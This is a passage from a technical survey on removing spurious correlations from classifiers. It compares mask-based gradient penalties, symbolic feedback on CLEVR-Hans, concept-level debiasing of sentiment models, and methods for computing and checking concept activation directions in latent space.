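Much of this evidence comes from small or older networks. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) applied the idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. The researchers took networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes.

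For each class, a language model proposes visible features, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and a segmentation model outlines them in the images. The resulting masks have 1s on the pixels that the network *should* use. The method then computes a relevance map Φ with a version of LRP for transformers and adds up three losses:

- Inside the mask it averages −log Φ, which is small when relevance is high.
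- Outside the mask it averages −log(1 − Φ), which is small when relevance is low.
- A consistency term rewards the network for giving a high probability to the class it already predicts, so that the fine-tuning doesn't destroy its ability to classify.

The method's annotation is spatial, despite its name. The method uses the words "long beak" only to find a region, and does not compute a concept direction from images with and without a long beak. If the language model outputs a concept with no location, such as a lion's "aggressive behaviour", the segmentation model returns an empty mask.

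The project page of Elisha and colleagues reports large accuracy gains for a standard vision transformer. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 27.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary ImageNet networks misclassify, and from 33.3% to 54.3% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, it rose from 30.3% to 48.5%.

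The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In the table comparing kinds of mask, accuracy on ImageNet-R rises from 33.8% to 36.7% after fine-tuning, a gain of 3 points instead of 18. The gain is 7 points instead of 21 on ObjectNet, and 10 instead of 14.5 on ImageNet-A. Results vary by less than one point between runs, so chance can't explain the difference. All the figures still show an improvement, and on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet it was about as large for classes that weren't part of the fine-tuning.

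Part masks also did somewhat better than whole-object masks, with 26.1% against 24.1% on ImageNet-A. The original model scored 16.1%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the finer masks.

When Elisha and colleagues removed the loss terms one at a time, removing the penalty outside the mask lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the reward inside the mask had no effect. This supports the decision of Ross and colleagues to shrink irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging relevant ones. However, removing the reward did lower accuracy by two points on ImageNet-R and about one point on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

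These benchmarks measure general robustness, so they don't show whether the method can remove a particular bias. The masks may even preserve one, because Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow features beyond the object itself. They give water as an example of useful evidence for a duck, but water is the misleading feature in the Waterbirds dataset.

### Better heatmaps without better predictions

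New heatmaps alone may not be enough to judge the correction. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much the heatmaps improved with a "wrong reason" score, the share of the masked area in which the heatmap exceeds a threshold based on its average value. On the skin photographs, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced this score from 35.2% to 0.9% when they computed the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

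They take the lower score as evidence that the correction is useful even without a gain in accuracy. They may be right, since their test set could hardly have revealed a gain. But training had directly minimised the Grad-CAM values inside the mask, so low values there show mainly that the optimisation worked. A different kind of heatmap provides a stricter check. With LIME, which hides parts of an image and records how the prediction changes, the score for the same networks fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%. With CDEP, the Grad-CAM score fell to 5.4%, but the LIME score rose slightly, to 67.4%.

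Elisha and colleagues found that a model's heatmaps can improve while its accuracy falls. When they fine-tuned without the consistency term, the relevance maps closely matched the outlines of the objects, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 81.5% to 79.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was 18.0%, compared with 24.1% for the full method. The full method, which used all three terms, improved both the maps and the accuracy.

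### Imprecise masks and badly chosen penalties

The input-gradient penalty still works fairly well with incomplete masks. When Friedrich and colleagues masked only the top half of each swatch in Decoy MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for complete masks. On images of clothes, the gain fell from 31.1 to 24.2 points. The Grad-CAM penalty lost about half of its benefit on digits, and the gain from counterexamples dropped from 20 points to 6.7 because the added copies still contained half of the swatch.

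Friedrich and colleagues also tried misplaced masks that covered an empty strip at the top or bottom edge of the image. These should make no difference, and the input-gradient penalty changed accuracy on the digits by only 3.3 points. The penalty on influence functions lowered accuracy by 22.1 points. CDEP improved it by 17.8 points, almost as much as with correct masks. CDEP's gain on this dataset therefore may not come from the information in the masks, and they question its reliability. A developer can run the same check by training once with misplaced masks. If the result is as good as with the real ones, something other than the masks is probably responsible.

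The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is harder to choose than most training settings. Developers usually pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out images, but if those images contain the same bias as the training images, this favours a network that still relies on the bias. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equal. In most of their experiments this meant a value of 1,000, and values ten times larger or smaller did little harm.

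If the penalty is too weak, the gradients inside the mask stay large and the network keeps using the feature, perhaps along with valid evidence. If it is far too strong, the cross-entropy hardly matters and the network does no better than guessing. The right strength also depends on the network. Elisha and colleagues had to tune the input-gradient penalty separately for each of their models and found the results sensitive to its strength.

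Even a well-chosen penalty can push the network from one bias to another, because it doesn't specify what the network should use instead. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches in the skin photographs, the new heatmaps highlighted dark corners in some pictures, another feature irrelevant to the diagnosis. Correcting this would require a second set of masks.

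## Why a mask cannot describe a bias without a location

A mask can mark pixels that the network should ignore, but it cannot single out one property of those pixels. This makes no difference for a band-aid beside a lesion, because nothing about the band-aid matters for the diagnosis.

The mask for a brightened X-ray has to cover the whole image, so the input-gradient penalty applies to the bones as well. Ross and colleagues note that a mask of all ones encourages small gradients throughout the input, which can improve generalisation on its own, as Drucker and Le Cun found in 1992. But the annotator would draw the same mask for a tint, an overall blur or a hidden message, so the mask contains no information about which of these the network should stop using.

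### An image with four pixels

A small invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an image has four pixels in a row. The task evidence is a pattern of alternating bright and dark pixels, called "shape" here, and the misleading feature is the brightness of the whole row. Two vectors of length 1 represent them:

s = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 for shape

u = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 for brightness

A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights are

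w = a·s + b·u

where a is the model's sensitivity to shape and b its sensitivity to brightness. With a = 1 and b = 2, the weights are (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5), and the model responds twice as strongly to brightness as to shape. A good correction would keep a = 1 and reduce b to 0, which gives the weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

The input gradient of a linear model's score is its weight vector w. A mask penalty sums the squared weights inside the mask, while a penalty on the brightness direction u squares the dot product w·u.

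| Penalty | Formula | Biased model (a = 1, b = 2) | Corrected model (a = 1, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over all four pixels | a² + b² | 5 | 1 |
| Mask over the first two pixels | (a² + b²)/2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Brightness direction, (w·u)² | b² | 4 | 0 |

The full mask penalises shape and brightness equally. Its penalty reaches zero only when a and b are both zero, and the model then ignores the image. Masking half of the image doesn't help either, because the ratio of the two sensitivities stays the same. If the first two weights drop to zero and the others don't change, the weights become (0, 0, 1.5, 0.5). The model's sensitivity is then 0.5 to shape and 1 to brightness. Only the penalty on the brightness direction removes b without changing a.

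A mask penalty squares each weight before adding the results, so positive and negative weights can't cancel, whatever ones and zeros the mask contains. It therefore penalises even the corrected model, none of whose weights are zero. The direction penalty adds the weights before squaring, and in the corrected model they cancel, which is why brightening the whole row has no effect on the model's score.

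Even with the ordinary training error included, a full mask can leave the model relying mostly on brightness rather than shape. Suppose every training image of one class is s + 2u, every image of the other class is −(s + 2u), and the model needs a score of 1 for the first class. Using shape alone (a = 1, b = 0) achieves this at a penalty of 1. Using mostly brightness (a = 0.2, b = 0.4) achieves it at a penalty of 0.2, the lowest possible, because brightness is the stronger signal and needs smaller weights. A test image with the shape of the first class and the brightness of the second, s − 2u, then gets a score of −0.6, so the model puts it in the wrong class.

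### When a direction in pixel values is enough

Dreyer and colleagues write that annotations of the input work only for biases with a location. The example supports this for masks, but not for the input space in general, because the penalty on the brightness direction works on pixel values without latent activations. A mask cannot do the same because it can only switch individual pixels on or off.

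For a uniform brightening, a developer could therefore penalise the input gradient along u, or subtract the average brightness from each image before it reaches the network. Neither option requires annotating individual images, but both assume that brightness is irrelevant to the task and separate from the task evidence. The second assumption holds in the example because s and u are perpendicular. If the shape were (1, 0, 1, 0), images with the shape would also be brighter on average than images without it, and removing u would remove part of the shape.

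A direction in pixel values also has to be the same in every image, and many misleading features don't meet this condition:

- A scanner that multiplies all values by 1.2 adds 20 to a pixel with the value 100 and 40 to a pixel with the value 200. The change depends on what the image shows.
- A message hidden in the last binary digits changes only the digits that don't already match it, and these differ from image to image.
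- A ruler can lie anywhere in a photograph. Masks can deal with this because an annotator draws a new one for each image, but a fixed direction in pixel values can't follow the ruler.

Latent space is useful in such cases. If adding a feature to an image changes the prediction, it must also change the latent activations, because the network's head receives only those activations. They may change in the same direction across images even when the pixel values don't, though this isn't guaranteed. A mask lacks this advantage, and in Dreyer and colleagues' experiments the input-gradient penalty tended to fail on both brightness and hidden messages.

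### A misleading property of the right object

A bias can also lack a location of its own because it is a property of the very object the network should be looking at. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, created a dataset for this problem, called CLEVR-Hans. It consists of computer-generated scenes with several objects that vary in shape, size, colour, material and position. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

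- Scenes in class 1 contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training images but has a random colour in the test images.
- Scenes in class 2 contain a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in the training images but can be metal or rubber in the test images.
- Scenes in class 3 contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere in all images, so there is no misleading property.

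The larger version, CLEVR-Hans7, has seven classes, four of them with a misleading property. Some of its rules also involve the position or number of objects. Both versions have 3,000 training images and 750 test images per class.

A mask cannot separate the cube's grey colour from the cube. If the mask marks the cube's pixels as irrelevant, the network also loses the cube's shape and size, which define class 1. If it marks them as relevant, the network can keep using the colour.

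Stammer and colleagues tested masks of the relevant objects by training a convolutional network with a penalty on the difference between the masks and its Grad-CAM heatmaps. For comparison, they built a *neuro-symbolic* model, which first translates the image into a table with a row for each object and a column for each named property, such as "cube", "large" or "grey". It then predicts the class from the table. The feedback for this model marked the table entries that should count, which for class 1 include "large" and "cube" but not "grey".

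The symbolic feedback is therefore also a kind of mask, but its entries correspond to properties instead of pixels, so an annotator can leave out a cube's colour and keep its shape.

The table below gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Feedback | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | None | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Convolutional network | Masks of the relevant objects | 70.8 | 89.3 |
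| Neuro-symbolic model | None | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Neuro-symbolic model | Relevant table entries | 91.3 | 95.0 |

All four models scored at least 96% on validation images that had the same misleading properties as the training images, so the difference between their validation and test accuracy shows how much they relied on these properties. On CLEVR-Hans3, training with masks barely improved the convolutional network. Its heatmaps then clearly highlighted the relevant objects, but they couldn't show which property of those objects the network was using.

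The results for CLEVR-Hans7 are less clear-cut. Masks raised accuracy by 4.8 points and symbolic feedback raised it by 4.0, but the convolutional network, which was corrected with masks, had more errors to begin with. Masks removed 31% of its errors, while symbolic feedback removed 44% of the other model's. The uncorrected network may have been relying partly on the wrong objects, which masks can fix. Grey may also have been a weaker cue in this version because, as Stammer and colleagues point out, with more classes, more images from other classes contain a large grey cube.

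The two models also differ in more than the feedback they received. The neuro-symbolic model was 11 points ahead on CLEVR-Hans3 before any correction, so the gain within each model is better evidence than the difference between their final scores. The masks marked the pixels to use, so the experiment didn't test the penalty on input gradients at pixels to ignore. That penalty would have the same problem, because its mask would also have to include or exclude the whole cube.

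### What symbolic feedback requires

Symbolic feedback can apply to a whole dataset at once. Stammer and colleagues tested a single rule that grey should never influence a prediction. They implemented it by applying Ross and colleagues' penalty to the "grey" column of the table, and accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%.

Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since this figure is the average of the three classes, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied considerably between runs, but a drop this large suggests that the correction harmed those two classes, even though the rule specifies the misleading property exactly. With the complete class rules as feedback instead, average accuracy reached the 91.3% in the table above. These rules contain far more information than a concept label because they specify which properties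 define each class, and a developer who could write them might not need a neural network to apply them.

The larger requirement is the table itself. Stammer and colleagues produced it with Slot Attention, a module that separates a scene into its objects. They had trained it on the original CLEVR dataset, using the correct shape, size, colour, material and position of every object. This information is available for computer-generated scenes because the program that draws them needs it. For photographs of skin lesions, someone would have to decide which properties to record and then label them. Errors in the table also limit the corrected model's accuracy, which was close to perfect on the test set when the input table was correct.

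Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, use explicit logical rules instead of the network that reads the table. Their system turns the properties of each object into statements with probabilities, such as "object 3 is red", and derives the class from these statements and a set of weighted rules. A rule that doesn't mention colour can't use the colour entries. But the developer has to define all permitted properties and relations in advance. If the tint of a laboratory's stain isn't among them, no rule can refer to it.

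### Coloured digits without a drawn mask

CDEP, the penalty based on contextual decomposition, partly corrected a colour bias by penalising pixels, which seems to contradict the argument so far. Rieger and colleagues gave each class of handwritten digits its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images. An uncorrected network classified 0.2% of the test images correctly, while guessing would get about 10% right, so it was relying almost entirely on colour.

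The colour lies in the same pixels as the digit, so a mask over one covers the other. Heatmaps cannot separate the two either. Stammer and colleagues trained a network on similar data, and it classified a zero in the colour of the training nines as a nine. The heatmap highlighted the zero, which is the correct object, but did not show that colour had caused the error.

For each batch, Rieger and colleagues sampled single pixels instead of drawing masks. They chose more often from the positions where digits usually have strokes, and penalised what each pixel contributed on its own. Contextual decomposition can separate this from what the pixel contributes in combination with others. Because a single pixel has a colour but a shape needs several, the penalty discourages the use of colour but not of shape. An input gradient mixes the two kinds of contribution, because changing one pixel of a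 stroke affects both the colour and the shape.

This penalty raised accuracy to an average of 31.0% over thirty runs. The input-gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%. A penalty on expected gradients raised it to 10.0%, but only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image.

CDEP is therefore only a partial exception, since the corrected network still misclassified more than two thirds of the digits. The cause of the improvement is also in doubt, because CDEP helped on digits with grey swatches even when the masks were misplaced. Rieger and colleagues report that accuracy on the coloured digits increased with the strength of the penalty, but they didn't test an equally strong penalty on something irrelevant.

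The method also requires the developer to know, without help from the mask, that the misleading feature is visible in single pixels and that the task evidence is not. This is true of coloured digits, but not of skin lesions, where the colour of a spot helps with the diagnosis, or of a misleading texture, which is itself a pattern of several pixels. Where the assumption holds, there may be a simpler solution. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that reducing their images to a single colour channel would have solved the task, and that they chose the task only to measure the effect of the penalty.

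### Concepts that many different words express

Texts have the same problem when the misleading feature is a topic instead of a particular word. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) studies classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. In its collection of Yelp reviews, most reviews that mention food are positive, so a classifier can learn to treat any mention of food as evidence that a review is positive. Even if a mask covers the words "salsa" and "burgers" in the training data, the classifier can still apply the association to a review of a "Thai steak".

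This can happen even if the words "Thai steak" never appeared in training, because language models represent related words with similar latent activations. Zhou and colleagues found that, in a model trained on shoe reviews, words for the same concept formed clusters, such as "maroon", "teal" and "taupe" for colour. A classifier that links some words in a cluster to positive reviews is likely to link the others to them too.

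To measure the bias, Zhou and colleagues compare how a concept changes accuracy on positive and on negative reviews:

bias = (accuracy on positive reviews with the concept − accuracy on positive reviews without it) − (accuracy on negative reviews with the concept − accuracy on negative reviews without it)

Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the positive reviews that mention food and 93% of those that don't. For negative reviews, the figures are 88% and 90%. The bias is 2 − (−2) = 4 points. A bias of zero means the concept doesn't shift predictions toward either class.

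They compared three corrections of the training data. The first, a simple form of masking, substituted a neutral placeholder for the ten words most strongly associated with a concept. The second deleted reviews until the concept appeared equally often with each label. The third achieved the same balance by adding reviews, which ChatGPT created by inserting the concept into existing reviews without changing their sentiment, for instance by adding a complaint about the small café to a negative review of a zoo. The table shows the average size of the bias in points, calculated from their results for eight concepts with DistilBERT, a small language model, and ten concepts with the larger LLaMA 2.

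| Training data | DistilBERT | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Ten words masked | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Reviews deleted for balance | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Reviews added for balance | 2.7 | 2.9 |

With DistilBERT, masking removed little of the bias, and the bias increased for two of the eight concepts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned more than a link between a few words and a label. But with LLaMA 2, masking did about as well as adding reviews. Even with DistilBERT, masking reduced the bias for food in Yelp reviews to 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 for adding reviews.

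The test was also a weak test of masks, because the measure that selected the ten words tends to favour rare words. The masks therefore probably covered only a small share of each concept's mentions. A longer list would cover more of them, but it would eventually include words that also carry evidence for the task. "Soggy" indicates both that a review is about food and that the reviewer disliked it. Masking the word hides both, just as masking a grey cube hides its shape.

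*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes information about the concept from the text's *embedding* instead of looking for words. The embedding is the list of latent activations with which a language model represents the whole text. First, the language model GPT-4o assigns a concept to each review, and a concept classifier learns to predict these concepts from the embeddings. A small network then learns to transform each embedding so that the concept classifier does no better than chance. Another network reconstructs the original embedding from the transformed one, and a penalty on its errors discourages the loss of other information. Finally, the sentiment classifier learns from embeddings that closely match the transformed ones.

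Kocak and colleagues trained models on reviews whose concepts were strongly linked to a label and tested them on reviews with balanced concepts. With the language model RoBERTa, CURE raised accuracy on the balanced reviews from 78.8% to 83.5% for films and from 89.3% to 91.5% for Yelp. RAZOR, which uses a language model to rewrite the training texts, had almost no effect, with accuracies of 78.7% and 89.5%. Kocak and colleagues attribute this to RAZOR's focus on words instead of concepts. They didn't compare CURE with adding reviews, as Zhou and colleagues did, and their accuracy figures don't measure how much bias remains for a single concept such as food.

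The method is called unsupervised because no person has to annotate the reviews, but it needs concept labels from GPT-4o. The method can also remove too much. Without the network that reconstructs the embeddings, accuracy on the balanced Yelp reviews was 79.8%, almost ten points lower than with no correction.

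## Labelling a concept and finding its direction

A correction in latent space uses a concept direction instead of a mask. Finding that direction takes three things:

- a set of images that contain the feature and a set that don't, with a label for each image
- a layer in which the network encodes the feature roughly linearly, meaning that adding the feature to an image shifts the latent activations by about the same vector whatever else the image shows
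- a calculation that recovers this vector from the two sets without mixing in other differences between them.

The annotator provides only the labels, and the developer chooses the layer and the method for calculating the direction. A mistake in either choice is harder to notice than a badly drawn mask, because the direction is a list of several hundred numbers, which is hard to check by eye.

### Which images to label

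Both sets should come from the same class. Dreyer and colleagues computed every direction this way. For the brightened hand X-rays, they compared brightened and ordinary images of children aged 92 to 137 months, the only age group in which they had added brightness.

For example, suppose some X-rays from one age group have been brightened, and that one latent activation rises with brightness and another with the bone structure typical of that group. The average activations are (1, 1) for the group's brightened X-rays, (0, 1) for its ordinary ones, and (0, 0) for X-rays of other ages. Comparing brightened and ordinary X-rays within the group gives the direction (1, 0), which represents only brightness. Comparing the brightened X-rays with those of other ages gives (1, 1), and a correction along this direction would suppress bone structure as much as brightness.

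Practitioners often draw the negative examples at random from the whole training set, because random examples need no labels. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) analyses this practice. Random sampling is risky for a misleading feature, which by definition occurs mostly with one class. If the age group made up a fifth of the X-rays, random negatives would average about (0, 0.2), and the direction would be (1, 0.8).

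Choosing images from one class doesn't remove every unwanted difference between the images with the concept and those without it. If most photographs with band-aids came from a clinic whose camera adds a slight tint, the band-aid direction would also contain the tint. The labels don't show this, so someone has to look through both sets of images for other differences.

Random labelling errors do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose annotators overlook band-aids at random, so that a tenth of the photographs in the negative set contain one. The difference between the two averages shrinks by a tenth but still points the same way. If annotators mostly miss pale band-aids, however, the positive set contains too many vivid ones, and the direction shifts towards vividness.

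### How many labels are enough

The number depends on how far the feature shifts the activations compared with the ordinary variation between images. If the direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, its expected squared error is

V₊/n + V₋/N

where n is the number of positive examples, N the number of negative ones, and V₊ and V₋ the total variance of the activations within each set. With 50 examples in each set and both variances equal to 1, the error is 0.04. Raising N to 500 lowers it to 0.022, and no number of further negatives can bring it below 0.02. Once negatives are plentiful, only more positives help.

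Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of the direction falls roughly as 1/N for several kinds of linear classifier too, and confirm it in experiments with images, text and tables. They keep the positive examples fixed, so their analysis covers how much the direction varies with the choice of negatives and leaves out the error that comes from having few positives. In practice, positives are scarcer than negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of images with labelled concepts, has about 50 examples.

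A few hundred positive examples can be enough to find the direction of a planted feature. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) stamped a time and date onto 1% of the melanoma photographs in a collection of 25,331 images, or at most 253 photographs. The resulting direction was good enough to correct a network that had learned to rely on the stamp. But more labels reduce only the random error. If a tint accompanies the band-aids throughout the collection, it stays in the direction no matter how many photographs an annotator labels.

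### Two ways to compute the direction

The older method trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their latent activations. The classifier computes a score h·a(x) + b, which should be high for images with the feature and low for the others. The weight vector h is the concept direction. The usual choice is a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between the sets as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression and the penalised regressions ridge and lasso are alternatives.

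The newer method computes how each activation varies together with the label:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

The sum runs over all labelled images. The label t is 1 for an image with the feature and 0 for one without, and ā and t̄ are the average activations and the average label. Dreyer and colleagues call the result a signal-CAV, while *Navigating Neural Space* calls it a pattern-CAV. With yes/no labels, the formula simplifies to

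h = (nN/(n + N)) · (ā₊ − ā₋)

where ā₊ and ā₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative sets. The factor in front affects only the length of h, so the covariance direction is simply the line from one average to the other.

A classifier predicts the label from all the activations together, whereas the covariance method uses the label to predict each activation separately. The two methods can therefore find very different directions.

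### A noisy activation

Suppose a layer has two activations:

a₁ = n and a₂ = t + n

Here t is the concept label and n is noise, meaning anything about the image that is unrelated to the feature. Adding the feature to an image changes t from 0 to 1 and leaves n alone, so the true direction is (0, 1). Four images illustrate what the two methods do:

| Feature present? | Noise n | Activations (a₁, a₂) | Score along (−1, 1) | Score along (0, 1) |
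|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| No | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | −1 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |

A classifier learns the direction (−1, 1), because a₂ − a₁ equals t exactly. The first activation contains no information about the feature, but subtracting it cancels the noise in the second. The covariance method gives (0, 1), the difference between the average activations with the feature, (0, 1), and without it, (0, 0). The two directions are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

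The classifier's direction is therefore the better detector, since it separates the images perfectly, whereas along the true direction one image without the feature scores higher than one with it. But a correction requires the direction in which the feature changes the activations, and the classifier's direction is not that direction. A head that computes a₁ + a₂ has the latent gradient (1, 1), so its real sensitivity to the feature is 1. Measured along the classifier's direction, (−1, 1), the sensitivity is 0, so a penalty on it would not change the head's reliance on the feature.

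Real activations also contain noise that they don't share. If the shared noise has variance v and each activation's own noise has variance s, the best separating direction is (−v/(v + s), 1). When the two variances are equal, this is (−0.5, 1), and its cosine similarity with the true direction rises to 0.89. The classifier's direction is furthest from the true one when the noise is mostly shared, because cancelling the shared noise then improves the separation most. *Navigating Neural Space* proves that both logistic regression and SVMs favour such noise-cancelling directions.

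Differences in scale between activations cause a separate problem for classifiers. Suppose a classifier has found the true direction, (1, 1). If the first activation becomes ten times larger in every image, the true direction becomes (10, 1). Unpenalised logistic regression compensates by dividing the first weight by ten, which gives (0.1, 1), and the cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.20. The first component of the difference between averages grows tenfold with the activation, so that difference still points in the true direction. Rescaling the activations before training the classifier helps, but in the experiments of *Navigating Neural Space* the covariance direction was still closer to the true one.

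The covariance method also has no settings to tune, whereas a classifier's direction depends on the strength of its regularisation (the penalty on large weights) and, when examples are few, on the random seed.

### Measuring alignment with the true direction

Nobody knows the true direction for a feature that was already in the data. Dreyer and colleagues could measure it because they had planted the features themselves. They took an image x, inserted the feature to get x̃, and recorded the change in the latent activations:

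Δa(x) = a(x̃) − a(x)

The researchers then calculated what they call the overall alignment, which is the cosine similarity between a concept direction and the average change over all images. The features were a message hidden in the last binary digits of skin photographs, a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, and the brightness of hand X-rays.

In VGG-16, a convolutional network, the covariance directions had an overall alignment of more than 90%, while directions from SVMs and the other regression methods had less than 60%. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, and a cosine of 0.6 is about 53 degrees. The pattern was similar in two newer architectures, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0.

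Alignment was lower when Dreyer and colleagues compared the direction with the change in each image separately, partly because inserting the feature changes some images very little. A black timestamp barely shows against a dark background. Brightening an X-ray moves every pixel value 30% of the way to white, which raises a value of 100 by 46.5 but a value of 240 by only 4.5, so an X-ray that is already bright hardly changes.

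*Navigating Neural Space* extends the comparison to all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and to computer-generated pictures of birds. The covariance direction was closer to the true one in every layer and on every dataset, while the SVM was better at separating images with the feature from those without it, as in the example with two activations.

The bird pictures also test whether a direction leads to correct conclusions about a network. Each of ten classes has one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts vary at random, so a network has to use the defining part. TCAV should therefore give that part a score far from 0.5, the value for a concept with no influence. With covariance directions, the scores for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible. Classifier directions understated the influence, and for one wing concept in VGG-16 they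 made the wing appear to count against its own class. In ResNet-18, every method gave the correct result.

These experiments favour the covariance method because researchers planted the feature in randomly chosen images of a class. The images with and without the feature therefore differ on average only in that feature, and the difference between their averages is an unbiased estimate of the true direction. Real band-aids don't occur at random. If the noise in the earlier example were, say, 0.5 higher on average in images with the feature, the averages would differ by (0.5, 1.5) and the covariance direction would also be wrong. The method's advantage over classifiers is therefore well supported for noise unrelated to the label, but an alignment above 90% may not carry over to naturally occurring features.

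Both methods can use the same labels. In their study of medical images, Pahde and colleagues use SVM directions to search for more images that contain a feature, and they recommend covariance directions for correcting the network.

### Choosing a layer

Early layers of a network tend to respond to simple features such as colours and edges, and later layers to objects such as band-aids, so an early layer may have no direction for an object. When Pahde and colleagues ranked chest X-rays along a pacemaker direction, the ranking separated X-rays with pacemakers from the others in late layers but not in early ones.

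This rule doesn't settle which layer to use. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer throughout, and their brightness direction was well aligned there even though brightness is a simple feature. They leave open how to find the best layer for a correction. The best layer may also depend on the purpose. In the medical study, the layer that ranked images best did not always best locate the feature within an image. Middle layers worked better for locating a timestamp, and earlier ones for locating the black microscope surround.

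A developer can use the same labels to compute a direction at several layers and compare them. Each layer needs its own direction because the activations at different layers are different quantities. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Nicolson and colleagues showing that directions for the same concept can be inconsistent from layer to layer.

### Pooling over positions

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces a 14 by 14 grid of activations for each of its 512 channels, or 100,352 numbers per image. A direction with that many entries would be hard to estimate from a few hundred labels, and it would depend on where the rulers or band-aids happened to be in the labelled photographs.

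Dreyer and colleagues therefore keep only the highest value in each channel (max-pooling), which leaves 512 numbers and discards the position, as in the clustering of latent relevances. Average pooling also discards the position, but it dilutes the signal from small objects. If a band-aid raises a channel from 0 to 10 at 4 of the 196 positions, the maximum rises by 10 and the average by only 0.2. Averaging loses less when a feature affects the whole image, as a tint does.

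*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) compared several methods of computing directions. It found that directions represented the intended concept more faithfully when the method disregarded position or matched the direction to the concept's outline, but matching the outline requires masks.

### Features without a single direction

Some features may not shift the activations in a consistent direction. Suppose a feature raises an activation by 1 in dark images and lowers it by 1 in light ones, and both kinds are equally common. The average activation is the same with and without the feature, so the covariance method returns zero. A linear classifier does no better than guessing, which makes the failure easy to notice.

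Another layer may encode the feature more simply. If none does, a *concept activation region*, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, can replace the direction. A non-linear classifier judges each image by how close its activations are to those of the labelled examples, so the images with the feature can form several separate clusters. A region can recognise the feature but doesn't provide the single vector that the usual latent-space corrections depend on.

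### Directions that need inspection instead of labels

A developer without concept labels can let a program propose directions and then look for one that matches the feature. Pahde and colleagues describe several sources of candidates in their medical study:

- **Single channels** need no calculation, but several channels may respond to the same feature, and one channel may respond to several unrelated features. In tests with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, directions computed from labels were generally better at finding images with a given feature than the best single channel.
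- **Matrix factorisation** approximates the activations of many images as combinations of a limited number of directions. The best-known version, principal component analysis, chooses the directions along which the activations vary most.
- **Sparse autoencoders** are small networks that learn to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them for each image. There can be more directions than activations, and ideally each one represents a single concept.

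These methods don't require labelling, but someone has to look at the images that most strongly activate each candidate and decide what they have in common. Pahde and colleagues describe a method by Neuhaus and colleagues that limits this work to the first 128 principal components and ranks them by how confidently the network classifies images along them.

The larger problem with matrix factorisation is that it may not find the desired direction at all. It finds patterns that explain the activations as a whole, and a faint brightening of a few hundred X-rays explains very little of them. A concept may also be split among several candidates, as gender was in Vitry and colleagues' search. Concept labels avoid both problems because they specify the feature in advance. Unsupervised methods are therefore more useful for discovering an unknown bias than for finding a precise direction for a known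 one.

People inspect these candidates, however, because nobody knows beforehand what they represent. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that directions computed from labels rarely get the same scrutiny, because users assume that such a direction represents the labelled concept.

### Signs of a misaligned direction

High accuracy is the most common reason for trusting a direction, but it is weak evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this with 148 objects, such as horses, cars and buildings. For horses, they first trained a linear classifier on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 images without horses that the classifier had wrongly labelled as horses, and trained a second classifier to distinguish these from other images without horses.

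The second classifier was given no examples of a horse, yet classifiers of this kind recognised the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. Features that accompany an object, such as its usual surroundings, are apparently enough for most of the accuracy. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions of a sink and a toilet, which often appear together. The similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because the first classifier selected the examples for the second, which made some similarity inevitable.

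Accuracy on the training images is even less informative. With 100 examples and far more activations than examples, a linear classifier separated all 148 objects perfectly.

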